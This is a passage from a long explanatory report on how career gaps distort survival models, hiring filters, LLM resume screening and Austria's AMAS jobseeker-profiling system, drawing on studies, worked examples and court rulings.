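Alligon and colleagues recommend checking for any period in which a person could not have had the event, and leaving them out of the count of people at risk during that period. Each row of the data has a start and a stop, so Nadia would have one row for months 0 to 5 and another for months 11 to 18. For the ten trainees, this gives a 74% chance of finishing within twelve months, compared with the 60% who did so by the calendar and the 80% who did so in active time. The rows cover the right months for Nadia, but the calculation still compares her with people at a different stage of the course. When she comes back in month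 11, she has done five months of study and is grouped with people who have done eleven.

### When something else happens first

Some departures are final. An employee who leaves a firm to care for a parent cannot later resign from the same job, so leaving for care is a competing event for resignation. The right quantity to estimate is then the cumulative incidence of resignation, the probability that an employee has resigned by a given time with no competing event before that. A common mistake is to censor people when they leave for care and apply Kaplan–Meier, as if they could still resign.

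Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025), in *Competing Risks*, proved how large the resulting error is. Let *F*ₙ(*t*) be the naive estimate, which treats competing events as censoring, and *F*(*t*) the correct cumulative incidence. Then

(*F*ₙ(*t*) − *F*(*t*)) / *F*ₙ(*t*) = P(a competing event came first | the event would otherwise have happened by *t*).

The naive estimate never understates the risk. It is the share of people who would have had the event by time *t* if nothing else could happen to them, while the correct figure is the share who had the event by then, before anything else happened. The difference is the share who would have had the event by time *t* but had something else happen first, which can't be negative. Dividing this difference by the naive figure gives the overstatement as a proportion of the naive estimate.

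Suppose that two groups of employees each have a hazard of resigning of 0.1 a year. The hazard of leaving for some other reason, such as care, illness or redundancy, is 0.02 a year in one group and 0.10 in the other. If the two hazards are constant and independent, the naive ten-year estimate is 1 − exp(−0.1 × 10) for both groups. With a competing hazard *c*, the correct one is

*F*(10) = 0.1/(0.1 + *c*) × (1 − exp(−10(0.1 + *c*))).

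| Within ten years | *c* = 0.02 | *c* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Resigned, naive estimate | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Resigned, correct estimate | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Error as a share of the naive estimate | 8% | 32% |
| Left for any reason | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The naive estimate is 46% higher than the correct figure for the second group. Jeanselme and colleagues mention women as a likely example of such a group, because women have historically been more likely than men to leave the workforce for caregiving and other non-voluntary reasons. They also list layoff, disability and retirement as competing events for resignation, and repayment, early repayment and death as competing events for loan default.

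Whether the error hurts people depends on what the model predicts. An employer that avoids people likely to resign will be too harsh on the second group, and a lender that overstates default will be too harsh on borrowers whose loans more often end some other way. If the event is completing a degree, the same numbers overstate the group's chance of success. Suppose a college offers an adviser to any student with less than an even chance of graduating, and that students in the second group often leave for good to care for someone. Their real chance is 0.43, so they should get an adviser, but the naive estimate of 0.63 means they aren't offered one.

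Correcting the estimate does not always favour carers either. The last row of the table shows that 86% of the second group leave within ten years for any reason, compared with 70% of the first. If the employer wants to avoid departures of any kind, an accurate model will still rank the second group lower.

#### How large the error is in real data

In health care, the error can be large. Alligon and colleagues cite an analysis of stem cell transplants in which the five-year risk of relapse was 0.515 when the researchers censored patients who died and 0.316 when they treated death as a competing event. In the Israeli COVID-19 data, Lucke and colleagues put the 30-day risk of dying in hospital at 0.37 when they censored patients who went home and at 0.24 when they treated discharge as a competing event.

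To test the theorem, Jeanselme and colleagues simulated 25 datasets of 30,000 people each, split between two groups with different chances of two competing events. On every dataset, they trained one standard statistical model and three neural networks, each once with the competing event modelled properly and once with it censored. By the end of the simulated period, the relative error was close to the theoretical value for all four models, with a typical deviation of 0.009 to 0.024. The neural networks were no better than the simpler model at avoiding the error, because flexibility cannot correct a wrong definition of who is still at risk. Differences in error between the groups also broadly followed the theory, though less closely.

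The next analysis used data from the Framingham Heart Study, which followed 4,434 patients for more than 20 years and is the basis of a widely used score for cardiovascular disease risk. Among patients aged 50 or over, 36.0% developed cardiovascular disease and 25.6% died from another cause, which was the competing event. Among younger patients, the figures were 17.7% and 11.0%. Accounting for these deaths improved the accuracy of the predicted probabilities more for the older patients, as the theorem would suggest.

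The researchers also applied an American guideline that recommends cholesterol-lowering drugs for people over 40 with at least a 10% risk over ten years. Using the correct model instead of the naive one would have spared 1.8% of the population unnecessary treatment, but would have missed a further 0.2% who needed it. Excess treatment under the naive model was 3.5 times larger for men than for women.

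This study is weaker evidence than the simulations. The share of men who died of other causes was only slightly higher than the share of women, 18.9% against 16.8%, and the researchers describe the difference as non-significant. The best model's probabilities also improved most at one year and hardly at all at ten. Because competing deaths accumulate over time, we would expect the opposite pattern from the theorem. None of the data concern jobs, loans or degrees. The theorem applies to all of these, but how much difference it makes depends on how common competing events are in each.

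### What the concordance index leaves out

Developers often use the concordance index to choose between survival models, including those that predict how quickly people reach an outcome. *Using interpretable survival analysis to assess hospital length of stay*, for example, uses it to judge predictions of how soon patients will leave hospital. Lillelund and colleagues surveyed 92 survival analysis papers from 2023 to 2025 for *Position*, and 62 of them reported the classic version, Harrell's index.

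If the company uses the trainees' real finish dates, Nadia and the other nine form 45 comparable pairs, 24 of which include at least one of the three people who took a break. If it censors those three at month 5, only 27 comparable pairs remain, and six of them include someone who took a break. Those six pair each of the three with the two trainees who finished in months 3 and 4. The records then don't show whether Nadia finished before or after any of the other seven trainees.

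Suppose a model wrongly predicts that all three leavers will finish straight after the month-4 trainee, ahead of the other five, but orders every other pair correctly. It scores a perfect 1 on the censored records, but on the real dates it gets 15 of the 45 pairs wrong and scores 0.67. The company would have no way to know that its model was badly wrong about the people who had been away.

The usual correction weights each observed outcome by the inverse of the probability of still being under observation at that time. The company was observing eight unfinished trainees just before the three departures and five afterwards, so the probability of remaining is 5/8. Every later finisher gets a weight of 8/5 = 1.6, the same number as in the Kaplan–Meier calculation. Uno's version of the concordance index uses the square of this weight, because a pair is useful only if both people are still under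 observation when the first of them finishes.

Weighting the concordance index helps when records end for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as the end of a study. Late outcomes are then under-represented, and an unweighted index mostly tests how well a model ranks people whose outcomes came early. Many predictors are strongest early on, so the score depends on how long the study lasted. Brentnall and Cuzick (2016), in *Use of the concordance index for predictors of censored survival data*, found in simulations that this can bias the classic index substantially. Because interruptions delay the outcome, the people missing from the early pairs will disproportionately be those whose trajectories were interrupted.

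The weights also have to reflect who is more likely to drop out of the records. Suppose carers and non-carers are equally numerous, and by month 8 the records still cover 80% of the non-carers but only 40% of the carers. Weighting the remaining non-carers by 1.25 and the remaining carers by 2.5 restores both groups to their full size. A single weight of 1.67, based on the overall coverage of 60%, would count carers at two thirds of their true number and non-carers at four thirds.

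No weighting corrects the index in Nadia's case. The faulty model still scores 1 because it correctly orders every pair that can be compared in the censored records, however the pairs are weighted. Weighting and Kaplan–Meier both use the people who stay to represent those who leave, so both are unreliable when censoring is informative.

Lillelund and colleagues tested a model on simulated data, so they could check it against the true event times. As they strengthened the link between censoring and the outcome, the model's true concordance fell from 0.634 to 0.609, and the true error in its predicted probabilities nearly tripled. Yet the standard metrics, calculated from the censored data, could show improvement. A year earlier, Lillelund, Qi and Greiner had proposed an alternative that models the link between censoring and event times directly. It cut the error in estimating a model's accuracy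 by 12–16% on average across 12 datasets, but analysts have to assume a mathematical form for the link and can't confirm from the data that they chose the right one.

Even with complete records, the concordance index measures only whether a model ranks people in the right order, so doubling everyone's predicted time does not change the score. In the Framingham study, the best model's index at one year was 0.958 when it accounted for competing deaths and 0.949 when it did not, a small difference given the variation between test runs. But the error in its predicted probabilities was 0.019 when it accounted for those deaths and 0.032 when it did not. An organisation that offers help to people below a fixed probability needs those probabilities to be accurate, and a good concordance index does not ensure that they are.

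A model's C-index can vary with the software used to calculate it. According to *The C-index Multiverse* (2025), programs treat ties and censoring differently, which can make comparisons between published models unfair. Versions of the C-index that compare groups, such as the one by Wang and colleagues, can show that a model ranks one group less accurately than another. But they rely on the same censoring weights, so the score can still be misleading for a group whose members leave for reasons connected with their outcomes.

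## How do hiring systems treat people with career gaps?

A career gap can get a job application rejected before anyone reads it. Many employers use recruitment software to rank or filter applicants, and some filters measure time out of work. Fuller, Raman and colleagues surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany for *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture. Among firms whose software ranked or filtered applicants, 48% used it to reject candidates for middle-skill jobs if their CVs showed more than six months without work.

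In a 2021 interview with the Harvard Gazette, one of the report's authors made a stronger claim, that half the companies in the United States have such a filter. But only 63% of the employers surveyed had the software, 94% of those used it to rank or filter candidates for middle-skill jobs, and 48% of that group had a gap filter. That means about 28% of all employers surveyed had one (0.63 × 0.94 × 0.48). The same calculation gives 34% for the United States, where 75% of employers had the software.

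This kind of filter has no information about why someone was away. It rejects people who were ill, nursing a relative or following a spouse to a military posting, and it treats a seven-month gap the same as a seven-year one. It also counts the search for work as part of the gap. Ines's three months with her mother would pass, but there is a 47% chance that she will still be looking for a job three months later, when her gap reaches six months. Every firm with the filter will then reject her, which slows her search and makes the gap longer.

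The filter described in the Harvard Gazette tests both recency (whether the applicant has worked in the last six months) and continuity (whether there is a long gap anywhere in the record). Ines would pass the first test as soon as she found a job, but a gap of more than six months could count against her under the second for the rest of her career. Employers also rank and filter by years of experience. This measure penalises gaps less because it uses the active clock, which counts only time at work, but a carer will still have fewer years than a colleague of the same age.

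Some employers judge their hiring by what happens afterwards. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign 70,000 applicants to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. One of their measures of success was retention after 30 days, which was 17% higher with the AI interviews. This is a fixed-window label, so an employee who leaves in the third week because her son is ill counts as a failure.

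Fuller and colleagues criticise gap filters, but they also recommend judging recruiters by how quickly new employees become fully productive and how fast they advance. Anyone who takes parental leave in their first year will probably do worse on both measures if the time on leave is counted. A firm that kept such records could easily train a screening model on them, and the model would give lower scores to people likely to take leave. This is plausible, but the recommendation is not evidence that firms do it. There is firmer evidence for gap filters and retention measures, because the survey and the experiment document their use.

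### What recruiters infer from a break

A model trained on past shortlists learns to predict recruiters' decisions, so their views of career gaps become part of its target. D'hert and colleagues measured these views in an experiment with 260 professional recruiters in Flanders. Each recruiter rated five fictional candidates for one of nine occupations, from kitchen worker to software developer, on scales from 0 to 10. The researchers told them that every candidate met the formal requirements. They randomly varied whether a candidate had worked continuously, been unemployed or taken a break to give care, along with the length of the break, the candidate's sex and other details.

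After a break of less than a year, carers scored 0.79 points lower than continuously employed candidates on whether the recruiter would invite them to interview, and 0.69 points lower on whether to hire them. For unemployed candidates, the differences were more than twice as large, at 1.75 and 1.67 points. The recruiters also rated candidates' personal qualities, and the table shows how each reason for a short break changed the ratings.

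| Reason for break | Interview | Commitment | Availability | Skills kept up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for an ill child | −0.94 | −0.84 | −1.57 | −0.34 |
| Caring for an ill parent | −0.64 | −0.52 | −0.88 | −0.41 |
| Caring for an ill partner | −0.65 | −0.32 | −0.78 | −0.49 |
| Foster care | −0.80 | −0.45 | −0.88 | −0.34 |
| Stay-at-home parenting | −0.90 | −0.97 | −1.45 | −0.72 |
| Unemployment | −1.74 | −1.20 | −1.07 | −1.29 |

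The differences between types of care in the interview column are small enough to be due to chance. The differences in expected availability are clearer, and recruiters thought people who had looked after their own children would be even less available than unemployed people. They rated carers as warmer than people who had never stopped work, and just as competent.

The recruiters weren't told whether the candidate's caring responsibilities had ended, so those who gave a low mark for availability were predicting that the candidate would be away again. A model trained on these decisions would make the same prediction even about people who, like Ines, no longer have anyone to care for.

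Longer breaks lowered interview ratings more, especially for unemployed candidates. Unemployed candidates with a break of more than three years received ratings 1.78 points lower than those with a break of less than a year. For carers, the difference was 0.73 points.

D'hert and colleagues also tested whether a reassuring sentence in a candidate's profile would help. Carers got higher ratings if their profile said they were flexible or adapted well to changing situations, but the same sentences helped continuously employed candidates about as much, so the difference between the two groups remained. Saying a carer had few responsibilities outside work made no significant difference, and none of the sentences helped unemployed candidates.

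Recruiters may treat real applicants differently from imaginary ones in a survey. In a field experiment, researchers send invented applications to real vacancies and count the callbacks (invitations to the next stage). Kristal, Nicks and colleagues summarise two earlier field experiments in *Reducing discrimination against job seekers with and without employment gaps*. Correll and colleagues studied parenthood rather than gaps, and found that mothers received half as many callbacks as childless women, while fathers faced no penalty. Weisshaar found that employed parents got about 1.8 times as many callbacks as parents who had lost their jobs, and about three times as many as parents who had left work to look after their children.

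Stay-at-home parents did worse than the unemployed in Weisshaar's study but better in the Flemish experiment. The type of care can't explain this, because both studies included stay-at-home parents. The studies differ in country and method, and either could be the reason. In both, a care break counted against applicants, but the size of the penalty differed.

### How software scores a gap

For *Bias and Discrimination Against Women and Parents in Semi-Automated Hiring Systems*, Njoto, Cheong and colleagues (2025) sent CVs that differed in the applicant's sex and parental leave to 211 American job advertisements. Fathers with a long leave received the worst response, followed by mothers with a long leave, women without one and men without one.

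Response rates don't show whether a program or a person turned an applicant down, so this is evidence about the whole hiring process rather than the software. The sample is also small for comparing four groups. If each advertisement received one CV, each group had about 53, and a difference between response rates of 20% and 30% could easily be chance. The penalty for leave is the firmer finding because it compares two of the groups with the other two. The extra penalty for fathers needs a larger test, especially as neither Weisshaar nor D'hert and colleagues found that men and women fared differently.

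*When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents* (Frermann, Njoto and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2023 test in which ChatGPT rated strong CVs from 0 to 100 for six occupations, 30 times per CV. Changing the applicant's sex made no difference to the ratings, but adding a gap for parental leave lowered them in all six occupations, for both mothers and fathers.

Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, added a sentence about two years of parental leave to 334 real CVs. They then asked Claude, GPT-3.5 and Bard whether each CV suited a job category, yes or no. Claude accepted significantly fewer suitable CVs from women when the CVs mentioned maternity leave, while GPT-3.5 and Bard showed no significant difference. When the models judged their own summaries of the CVs, Claude's penalty for maternity leave was no longer significant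 either, although many of the summaries still mentioned the leave.

These models are long out of date, and a penalty for career gaps could have shrunk, grown or reversed in newer ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models released over three years and found that racial bias had changed direction between generations.

In a more recent test at the University of Illinois, a student, Shatakshi Bhatnagar, and her team wrote 20 job descriptions and several versions of a CV for each (Moone, 2026, *MSBA research examines bias in AI résumé screening*). A language model consistently gave lower scores to CVs with an unexplained gap of one or two years. More polished language and more prestigious employers or universities had no significant effect.

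Twenty job descriptions are enough to detect a consistent penalty. If gaps made no difference and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 15 of the 20 scores would fall only about 2% of the time. But twenty descriptions are too few to compare a one-year gap with a two-year gap, or to show how the penalty varies between occupations. By contrast, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used 24,024 pairs of applications per model and found some racial differences as small as 0.4 percentage points.

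A small test also has to rule out the effect of editing the CV. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) rewrote the CVs of 102 invented candidates without changing their qualifications, for instance by turning bullet points into paragraphs, and compared pairs of candidates before and after. Even the model that was best at identifying the stronger candidate changed its decision in 29.6% of comparisons, and the least stable model did so in 45.6%. These were small open models, and larger ones may be steadier. Still, when a score falls after someone inserts a gap, some of the fall may come from the new wording or layout.

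### Why a model's opinion can differ from its scores

Language models tend to defend people with career gaps when asked for an opinion. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models whether they agreed that candidates with an employment gap perform as well on the job as those without one. It also asked about the opposite claim and repeated both questions 30 times in each of 12 languages. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour people with gaps, the models' average scores ranged from 0.34 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 1.78 for GPT-5.2.

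Three of the ten models gave answers that did not, on average, support the claim that people with career gaps perform equally well. Their overall scores were positive only because their answers opposed the claim that such people perform worse. An average of 0.34 can therefore hide answers that support neither claim.

A model could answer the question in *BiasLab* favourably and still mark down a CV with a gap. The question is about how well someone does the job once hired, but a screening score usually measures how well a CV fits a job description, which may include recent or continuous experience. The question is also only about the gap, so a model that answered unfavourably would be stating a prejudice outright. In a CV, the gap is one detail among many, and a model can take off a few points without giving a reason.

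The form of a model's answer also affects whether a penalty is visible. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found that yes-or-no decisions were not sensitive enough to reflect relevant changes in an applicant's qualifications. A candidate might lose five points out of 100 for a gap and still get a yes, which may be why ChatGPT penalised parental leave on a numerical scale in 2023 while GPT-3.5 showed no significant penalty in yes-or-no answers. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) similarly suggests that even the sex a model favours may depend on how the researchers frame the task. To find out how a model treats gaps, employers therefore have to test its scores with the prompt and scale they use.

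### Do people with gaps do the job worse?

One reason employers care about gaps is that skills fade or go out of date. Fuller and colleagues report that employers expect people with more recent experience to have better professional skills. They give this view some support, arguing that many occupations now change so quickly that people increasingly need to be in work to learn what employers want. The recruiters in Flanders thought carers had lost some of their skills, and that those away longer had lost more.

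If skills fade gradually, a six-month cut-off is a poor measure of the loss. It does not distinguish a bookkeeper who missed one change in the tax rules from a programmer whose main language has fallen out of use. Employers can also measure skills directly, as the recruitment firm in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment did with a standardised test.

Guey and colleagues know of no published study that directly tests whether people with career gaps perform worse after they are hired. They cite research showing that mothers who return after an interruption can earn up to 31% less, but lower pay may reflect both the mothers' performance and how employers treat them.

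*Hidden Workers* covers people whom hiring processes overlook, including carers, people with health problems, former prisoners, immigrants and veterans. It reports executives' opinions of these people's work, but no direct evidence of their performance. At firms that had hired more than 40 of them in the past year, around 60% of executives rated them better than other employees on productivity, quality of work, attendance and three other measures. Firms with bad experiences would probably have stopped hiring them, so these ratings come from a favourable sample. At firms that had hired none in the past year, about a third of executives still rated them better, so some of the answers must rest on little recent experience.

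A gap filter also prevents a firm from finding out whether the filter is justified. If the firm rejects everyone with more than six months away, it has no recent hires with such gaps to compare with other employees. A model trained on the firm's records therefore can't learn whether the rule is wrong. To find out, the firm would have to hire some of the people it normally rejects and see how they do.

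### Illness and imprisonment

A gap filter treats illness, prison and caring for someone the same way because they all leave the same blank on a CV. People who are ill seem to have an especially hard time finding work. In a survey of more than 8,000 workers for *Hidden Workers*, those with health problems reported an average of 32.5 applications and 1.6 full-time job offers over five years. That is one offer for every 20 applications, compared with one for every nine among people caring for children. These averages do not isolate the effect of a gap, because a continuing illness also limits the jobs someone can do and the two groups may have applied for different work.

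Former prisoners may face two filters. Fuller told WorkingNation that employers' systems screen for felony convictions and for gaps of more than six months. A firm that dropped its conviction filter to give former prisoners a chance but kept the gap filter would still reject most people who had served longer than six months.

A carer can explain a career gap with a reason that most people respect, but someone who has been in prison or had a psychiatric illness takes a greater risk by explaining it and may prefer not to. The model in the Illinois test penalised unexplained gaps, so a system that behaves the same way would probably most disadvantage people whose reasons carry the most stigma.

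### Replacing dates with years

Kristal and colleagues tested a way to hide career gaps on a CV. Between October 2019 and March 2020, they sent British employers 9,022 applications from a fictional mother called Sarah Smith, who had nine years of work experience. One version of her CV showed her still in work. Two others showed that she had left her last job two and a half years earlier, one without explanation and the other saying that she had left to look after her children. The fourth listed how many years she had spent in each job instead of the dates, so it showed her time in work rather than the calendar time that had passed.

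Kristal and colleagues report that the CV listing years of experience received about 8% more callbacks than the version without a gap and 15% more than the versions with one. Explaining the gap, which careers advisers often recommend, worked no better than leaving it unexplained.

The gap itself seems to have done less harm than the headline suggests. The CV that listed years of experience instead of dates beat the dated version without a gap by 2.9 percentage points and the dated versions with one by about 5, so the gap accounted for roughly 2 points. Judging by the study's standard errors, a difference of that size between any two versions could well be chance. Much of the benefit of listing years must therefore have come from something other than hiding the gap. In an online follow-up experiment, people remembered an average of 9.4 years of experience from a CV that listed years and 8.4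 from one that listed dates, when the true figure was 10. Listing years also raised the ratings of men and of applicants with as little as five or as much as 15 years of experience.

The field experiment changed the cover letter along with the CV, so it cannot show which change produced the extra callbacks. It also measured only callbacks, and an interviewer might still ask for the dates. Software that calculates employment history from dates might treat a CV without them as incomplete. Kristal and colleagues suggest that employers ask every applicant how many years they spent in each job instead of asking for dates, which could avoid that problem. They also warn that the format may hurt applicants in fields where taking longer looks bad. On an academic CV, for example, giving the number of years spent on a doctorate could draw attention to the time a break had added.

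## What happens when jobseekers are sorted by how soon they will find work?

People whose career gaps keep them from being hired stay on the unemployment register longer. A public employment service may then use the same employment history to decide how much help to give them. Austria's Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS) designed the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS) to do this. AMS began testing it in late 2018 and planned to make it compulsory nationwide at the start of 2021, but never did.

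### Two windows, three groups

AMAS predicted whether a client would meet each of two targets: at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months (short-term) and at least 180 days within 24 months (long-term). Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* that the system divided past clients into many small subgroups by 13 characteristics, including sex, age, nationality, education, health, childcare duties and employment over the previous four years. Each current client's score was the success rate of past clients in the same subgroup.

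| Group | Rule | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High chance | At least 66% chance of reaching the short-term target | Little support, and no wage subsidies, job creation schemes or costly courses |
| Medium chance | Everyone else | Intensive counselling and access to every programme |
| Low chance | Less than 25% chance of reaching the long-term target | Mainly cheaper counselling from an outside provider |

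AMS expected that people with high chances would find work anyway, and that people with low chances would gain too little from expensive programmes. AMAS therefore allocated support partly by need and partly by merit. To get full support, a jobseeker had to look needy enough to stay out of the high-chance group and promising enough to stay out of the low-chance group.

To complete 90 days of work within seven months, a jobseeker has to start by about the end of the fourth month. Suppose Tom and Ines each have a hazard of 0.25 a month of finding a job while searching, and keep the first job they find. Tom has four months to find one, which gives him a 0.63 chance of reaching the short-term target. Ines's three-month care break leaves her one month, and a 0.22 chance. Their chances of reaching the long-term target are almost the same, at 0.99 and 0.98, because both have more than a year in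 which to start.

With those chances, both would be in the medium group and get full support, so the three-month break would do Ines no harm. She would fall into the low-chance group only if caring took up about 17 of the 24 months. People with very long interruptions were the most likely to lose help because of them.

AMS never properly explained why it chose seven and 24 months. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reports that its contractor, Synthesis Forschung, said only that AMS had picked the periods, and that Austria's Ombudsman Board criticised the lack of a reason. Synthesis first said it had chosen the cut-offs to identify successes and failures as accurately as possible, but AMS later said the aim had been to concentrate errors in the medium group, where nobody would lose support because of a mistake.

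It is also unclear how much the low-chance group would have lost. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the group would have kept access to 90–95% of support measures but not to expensive specialist training. That could still be a large loss, because a few costly programmes can account for much of the spending.

### Sex, care duties and broken records

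Synthesis published a simplified version of the model as a formula in which each characteristic added to or subtracted from a person's score. Being a woman subtracted 0.14. If a man had a 66% chance of reaching the short-term target, a woman with the same record had about 63%, enough to move her from the high-chance group to the medium one. Kayser-Bril (2019), in *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*, reports that the formula also lowered the scores of disabled people, people over 30 and women with children, but not men with children.

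AMS's president defended counting care duties only in women's scores by saying that, in the data, they barely affected men's prospects. That may be true of fathers on average, since most of them are not the main carer. But a father who is the main carer would get the same score as a man with no such duties, so the system might put him in the high-chance group and withhold help he needs.

Critics feared that the deductions would push women into the low-chance group. AMS replied that women were under-represented in that group and that it was committed to spending half its resources on women. Allhutter and colleagues report that AMS discontinued a policy of equal funding soon afterwards. AMS also argued that the scores reflected the "harsh reality" of the labour market. This is a reasonable defence of the forecast, but it doesn't explain why someone who faces that reality should get less support.

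AMAS often used a separate model to score people with interrupted careers. It had different models for four populations: people with a complete employment record for the past four years, people with a fragmented record, people with what AMS called a migration background, and young adults. Each population had a model for each of two targets at each of the 12 points in a spell of unemployment when AMS could recalculate the score. That made 96 models, and AMS had published two of them by 2019.

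A separate model for people with incomplete records can prevent the system from treating missing years as years of failure, so it is not in itself a penalty. But Allhutter and colleagues say the populations were defined by how complete a record was, not by why it was incomplete. A woman returning from three years of childcare could therefore share a model with people whose records had gaps for different reasons. Allhutter and colleagues suspect that people with incomplete records would more often have been placed in the low-chance group, but they had no figures to test this. AMS reported precision (the share of predictions of a given kind that proved correct) of 80–91% for nine selected groups, so most of the models have no published figure.

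### A test on young people in Vienna

*Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the young-adult model from published figures and tested it on real jobseekers. The test used records for about 200 people, 30% of a sample of 678 people under 25 who registered as unemployed in Vienna in 2014.

The model classified 67% of the group correctly. Only about a third of the group reached the short-term target, so a rule predicting that nobody would reach it would have been right about as often. The reported rates imply that the model put only about 20 people in the high-chance group, and half of them did not reach the target. AMS had claimed 73% precision in its documentation.

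Most of those 20 or so people were women. About 39% of the women and 30% of the men in the test reached the target, but the model put roughly 21% of the women and 2% of the men in the high-chance group, which greatly exaggerated the difference. Among people who did not reach the target, the share wrongly placed in that group was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men. The women wrongly placed there would have been refused help they turned out to need.

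The critics had expected the opposite error, that women's scores would be too low. They had read the formula for people with complete records, in which being a woman lowered the score. In the young-adult model, being a woman raised the score, multiplying the odds of success by about 1.6, while care duties multiplied them by 0.09. If the model gave a young man a 70% chance of reaching the target, it would give an otherwise identical woman 79% if she had no children and 25% if she had a child. Most of the young women in the sample probably had no children, so the model would have raised their scores for being women without lowering them for care duties.

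Achterhold and colleagues also could not test what the critics feared most, that people would lose support because scores that were too low put them in the low-chance group. AMS had decided that nobody under 25 would go into that group, so the study covered only the boundary between high and medium chances, where people lose support if their scores are too high. AMAS could have made both errors, scoring young women without children too high and older mothers too low.

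The estimated difference between the sexes is imprecise because it rests on about 20 people in the high-chance group. The researchers had no direct record of care duties, so they counted every woman with a child as having them. The reconstructed scores may also be wrong, because the weights are base-10 logarithms of published odds ratios and the usual formula needs natural logarithms, which are 2.3 times as large. If the researchers did not convert them, the scores were too close to 50%. Too few people would then have passed the 66% cut-off, and the small increase for being a woman could have decided who did.

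Achterhold and colleagues suggest that young women may have reached the target more often because they took more short-term jobs. Under AMAS, a job that lasts 90 days counts as a full success even if it ends on day 91, so the label can make someone's prospects look better than they are.

The researchers then adjusted the predictions to make the error rates for women and men more equal. The gap between women and men in wrongful placements in the high-chance group fell from 19 points to 4. But the adjustment narrowed the gap partly by wrongly moving some men into that group, so they lost help they needed and the overall rate of wrongful placements rose from 7% to 11%.

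### Who gains most from help

The plan for the low-chance group assumed that expensive programmes did less for people with poor prospects than for people with middling ones. AMS had not tested this assumption. Eppel and colleagues, at the Austrian Institute of Economic Research (WIFO), tested it by studying people who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017, before AMAS could influence who got help. They reconstructed the three groups with cut-offs of 55% and 30%, to match the sizes of AMAS's groups more closely. They compared each person who entered a programme with up to four similar people who did not.

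The table shows how much each programme raised the share of participants in unsubsidised work three years later, in percentage points.

| Programme | Medium-chance group | Low-chance group |
|---|---|---|
| Wage subsidies, upper estimate | 18.3 | 23.9 |
| Wage subsidies, lower estimate | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Job creation in public and non-profit organisations | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Subsidies for courses on the open market | 5.7 | 6.5 |
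| Training from AMS's contractors | 4.5 | 2.3 |

There are two estimates of the effect of wage subsidies because some employers would have hired the same person without a subsidy. The upper estimate assumes that none would have, and the lower one that all would have. Earlier research put the share of such hires at about half, which gives an effect of about 12 points for the low-chance group and 10 for the medium-chance group. If the share was the same in both groups, the low-chance group gained more unless at least 85% of the hires would have happened anyway.

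Given the standard errors, the differences between the groups for job creation and course subsidies could be random variation, so the evidence that the low-chance group gained more comes mainly from wage subsidies. Even so, AMS's plan made sense only if the medium-chance group gained more, and it clearly did so only from training by AMS's contractors.

These estimates cover people whom advisers had chosen for a programme, and others in the low-chance group might have gained less. The researchers could match people only on recorded information, though this included 15 years of employment history, health and previous contact with AMS.

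Wage subsidies are especially relevant to people with interrupted careers. Employers could claim them for groups that included women returning to the labour market and people with health problems who were at high risk of long-term unemployment. Under AMAS, members of these groups who were classed as low-chance would mainly have been offered counselling instead, unless they still qualified under the subsidy's own rules.

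Judging programmes by quick results would also have undervalued some of them. Training and job creation at first reduced the share of participants in ordinary work, because people have less time to look for a job while they are taking part. The benefits came later, so if AMS had used its seven-month window to evaluate these programmes, it would have measured much of the initial drop in ordinary work but missed most of the benefits.

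How soon someone is predicted to find work is a poor guide to whether they will benefit from help. Ines and Karl had the same score but needed different things. In Kentucky, where the state required people predicted to claim benefits for a long time to use employment services, researchers cited by Eppel and colleagues found little systematic relationship between people's scores and how much the services helped them, although the requirement did shorten claims on average.

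### The courts and the advisers

Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS in August 2020, effective January 2021. It argued that AMS had no adequate legal basis for the profiling and that the system made automated decisions about individuals, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts. The Federal Administrative Court sided with AMS that December, but the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). The Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS again on 1 September 2025 because advisers kept full authority to override the scores, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025).

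AMS deleted AMAS in autumn 2020 because the ban also covered storing the data, and lost work worth about €2.5 million. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* quotes the head of AMS, Johannes Kopf, as saying that the agency will not revive the system. As of late 2026, AMAS is therefore lawful under the 2025 ruling but defunct, although Eurofound says the ruling supports its "continued use". After the ruling, the data protection authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal. The ruling concerned data protection, so it did not settle whether lower scores for women broke discrimination law.

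The court gave great weight to the advisers' judgement. AMAS did not account for motivation, addiction, debt or housing, so advisers were supposed to consider these in an interview before deciding on a client's group. An adviser could also have learned that a client like Ines no longer had anyone to care for. But the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *An algorithm for the unemployed?* concluded that AMAS would make counselling more efficient only if advisers mostly accepted its scores as a matter of routine. Having advisers judge each case made the system lawful, but it would have taken up much of the time AMAS was meant to save.

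Advisers do not always follow software. In a large field experiment in Swiss employment offices, which Eppel and colleagues cite, giving advisers a statistical support system did not significantly change their decisions.

### Predicting long-term unemployment in Flanders and Germany

Most employment services that use profiling try to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment to help them early. In Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, Desiere and Struyven compared the public employment service's model with a simple rule-based method. Achterhold and colleagues report that the model was more accurate overall. But it wrongly classed older people, disabled people and people of non-Belgian origin as high-risk more often than other jobseekers, and these differences were larger than under the rule-based method. Their size depended heavily on the cut-off for high risk.

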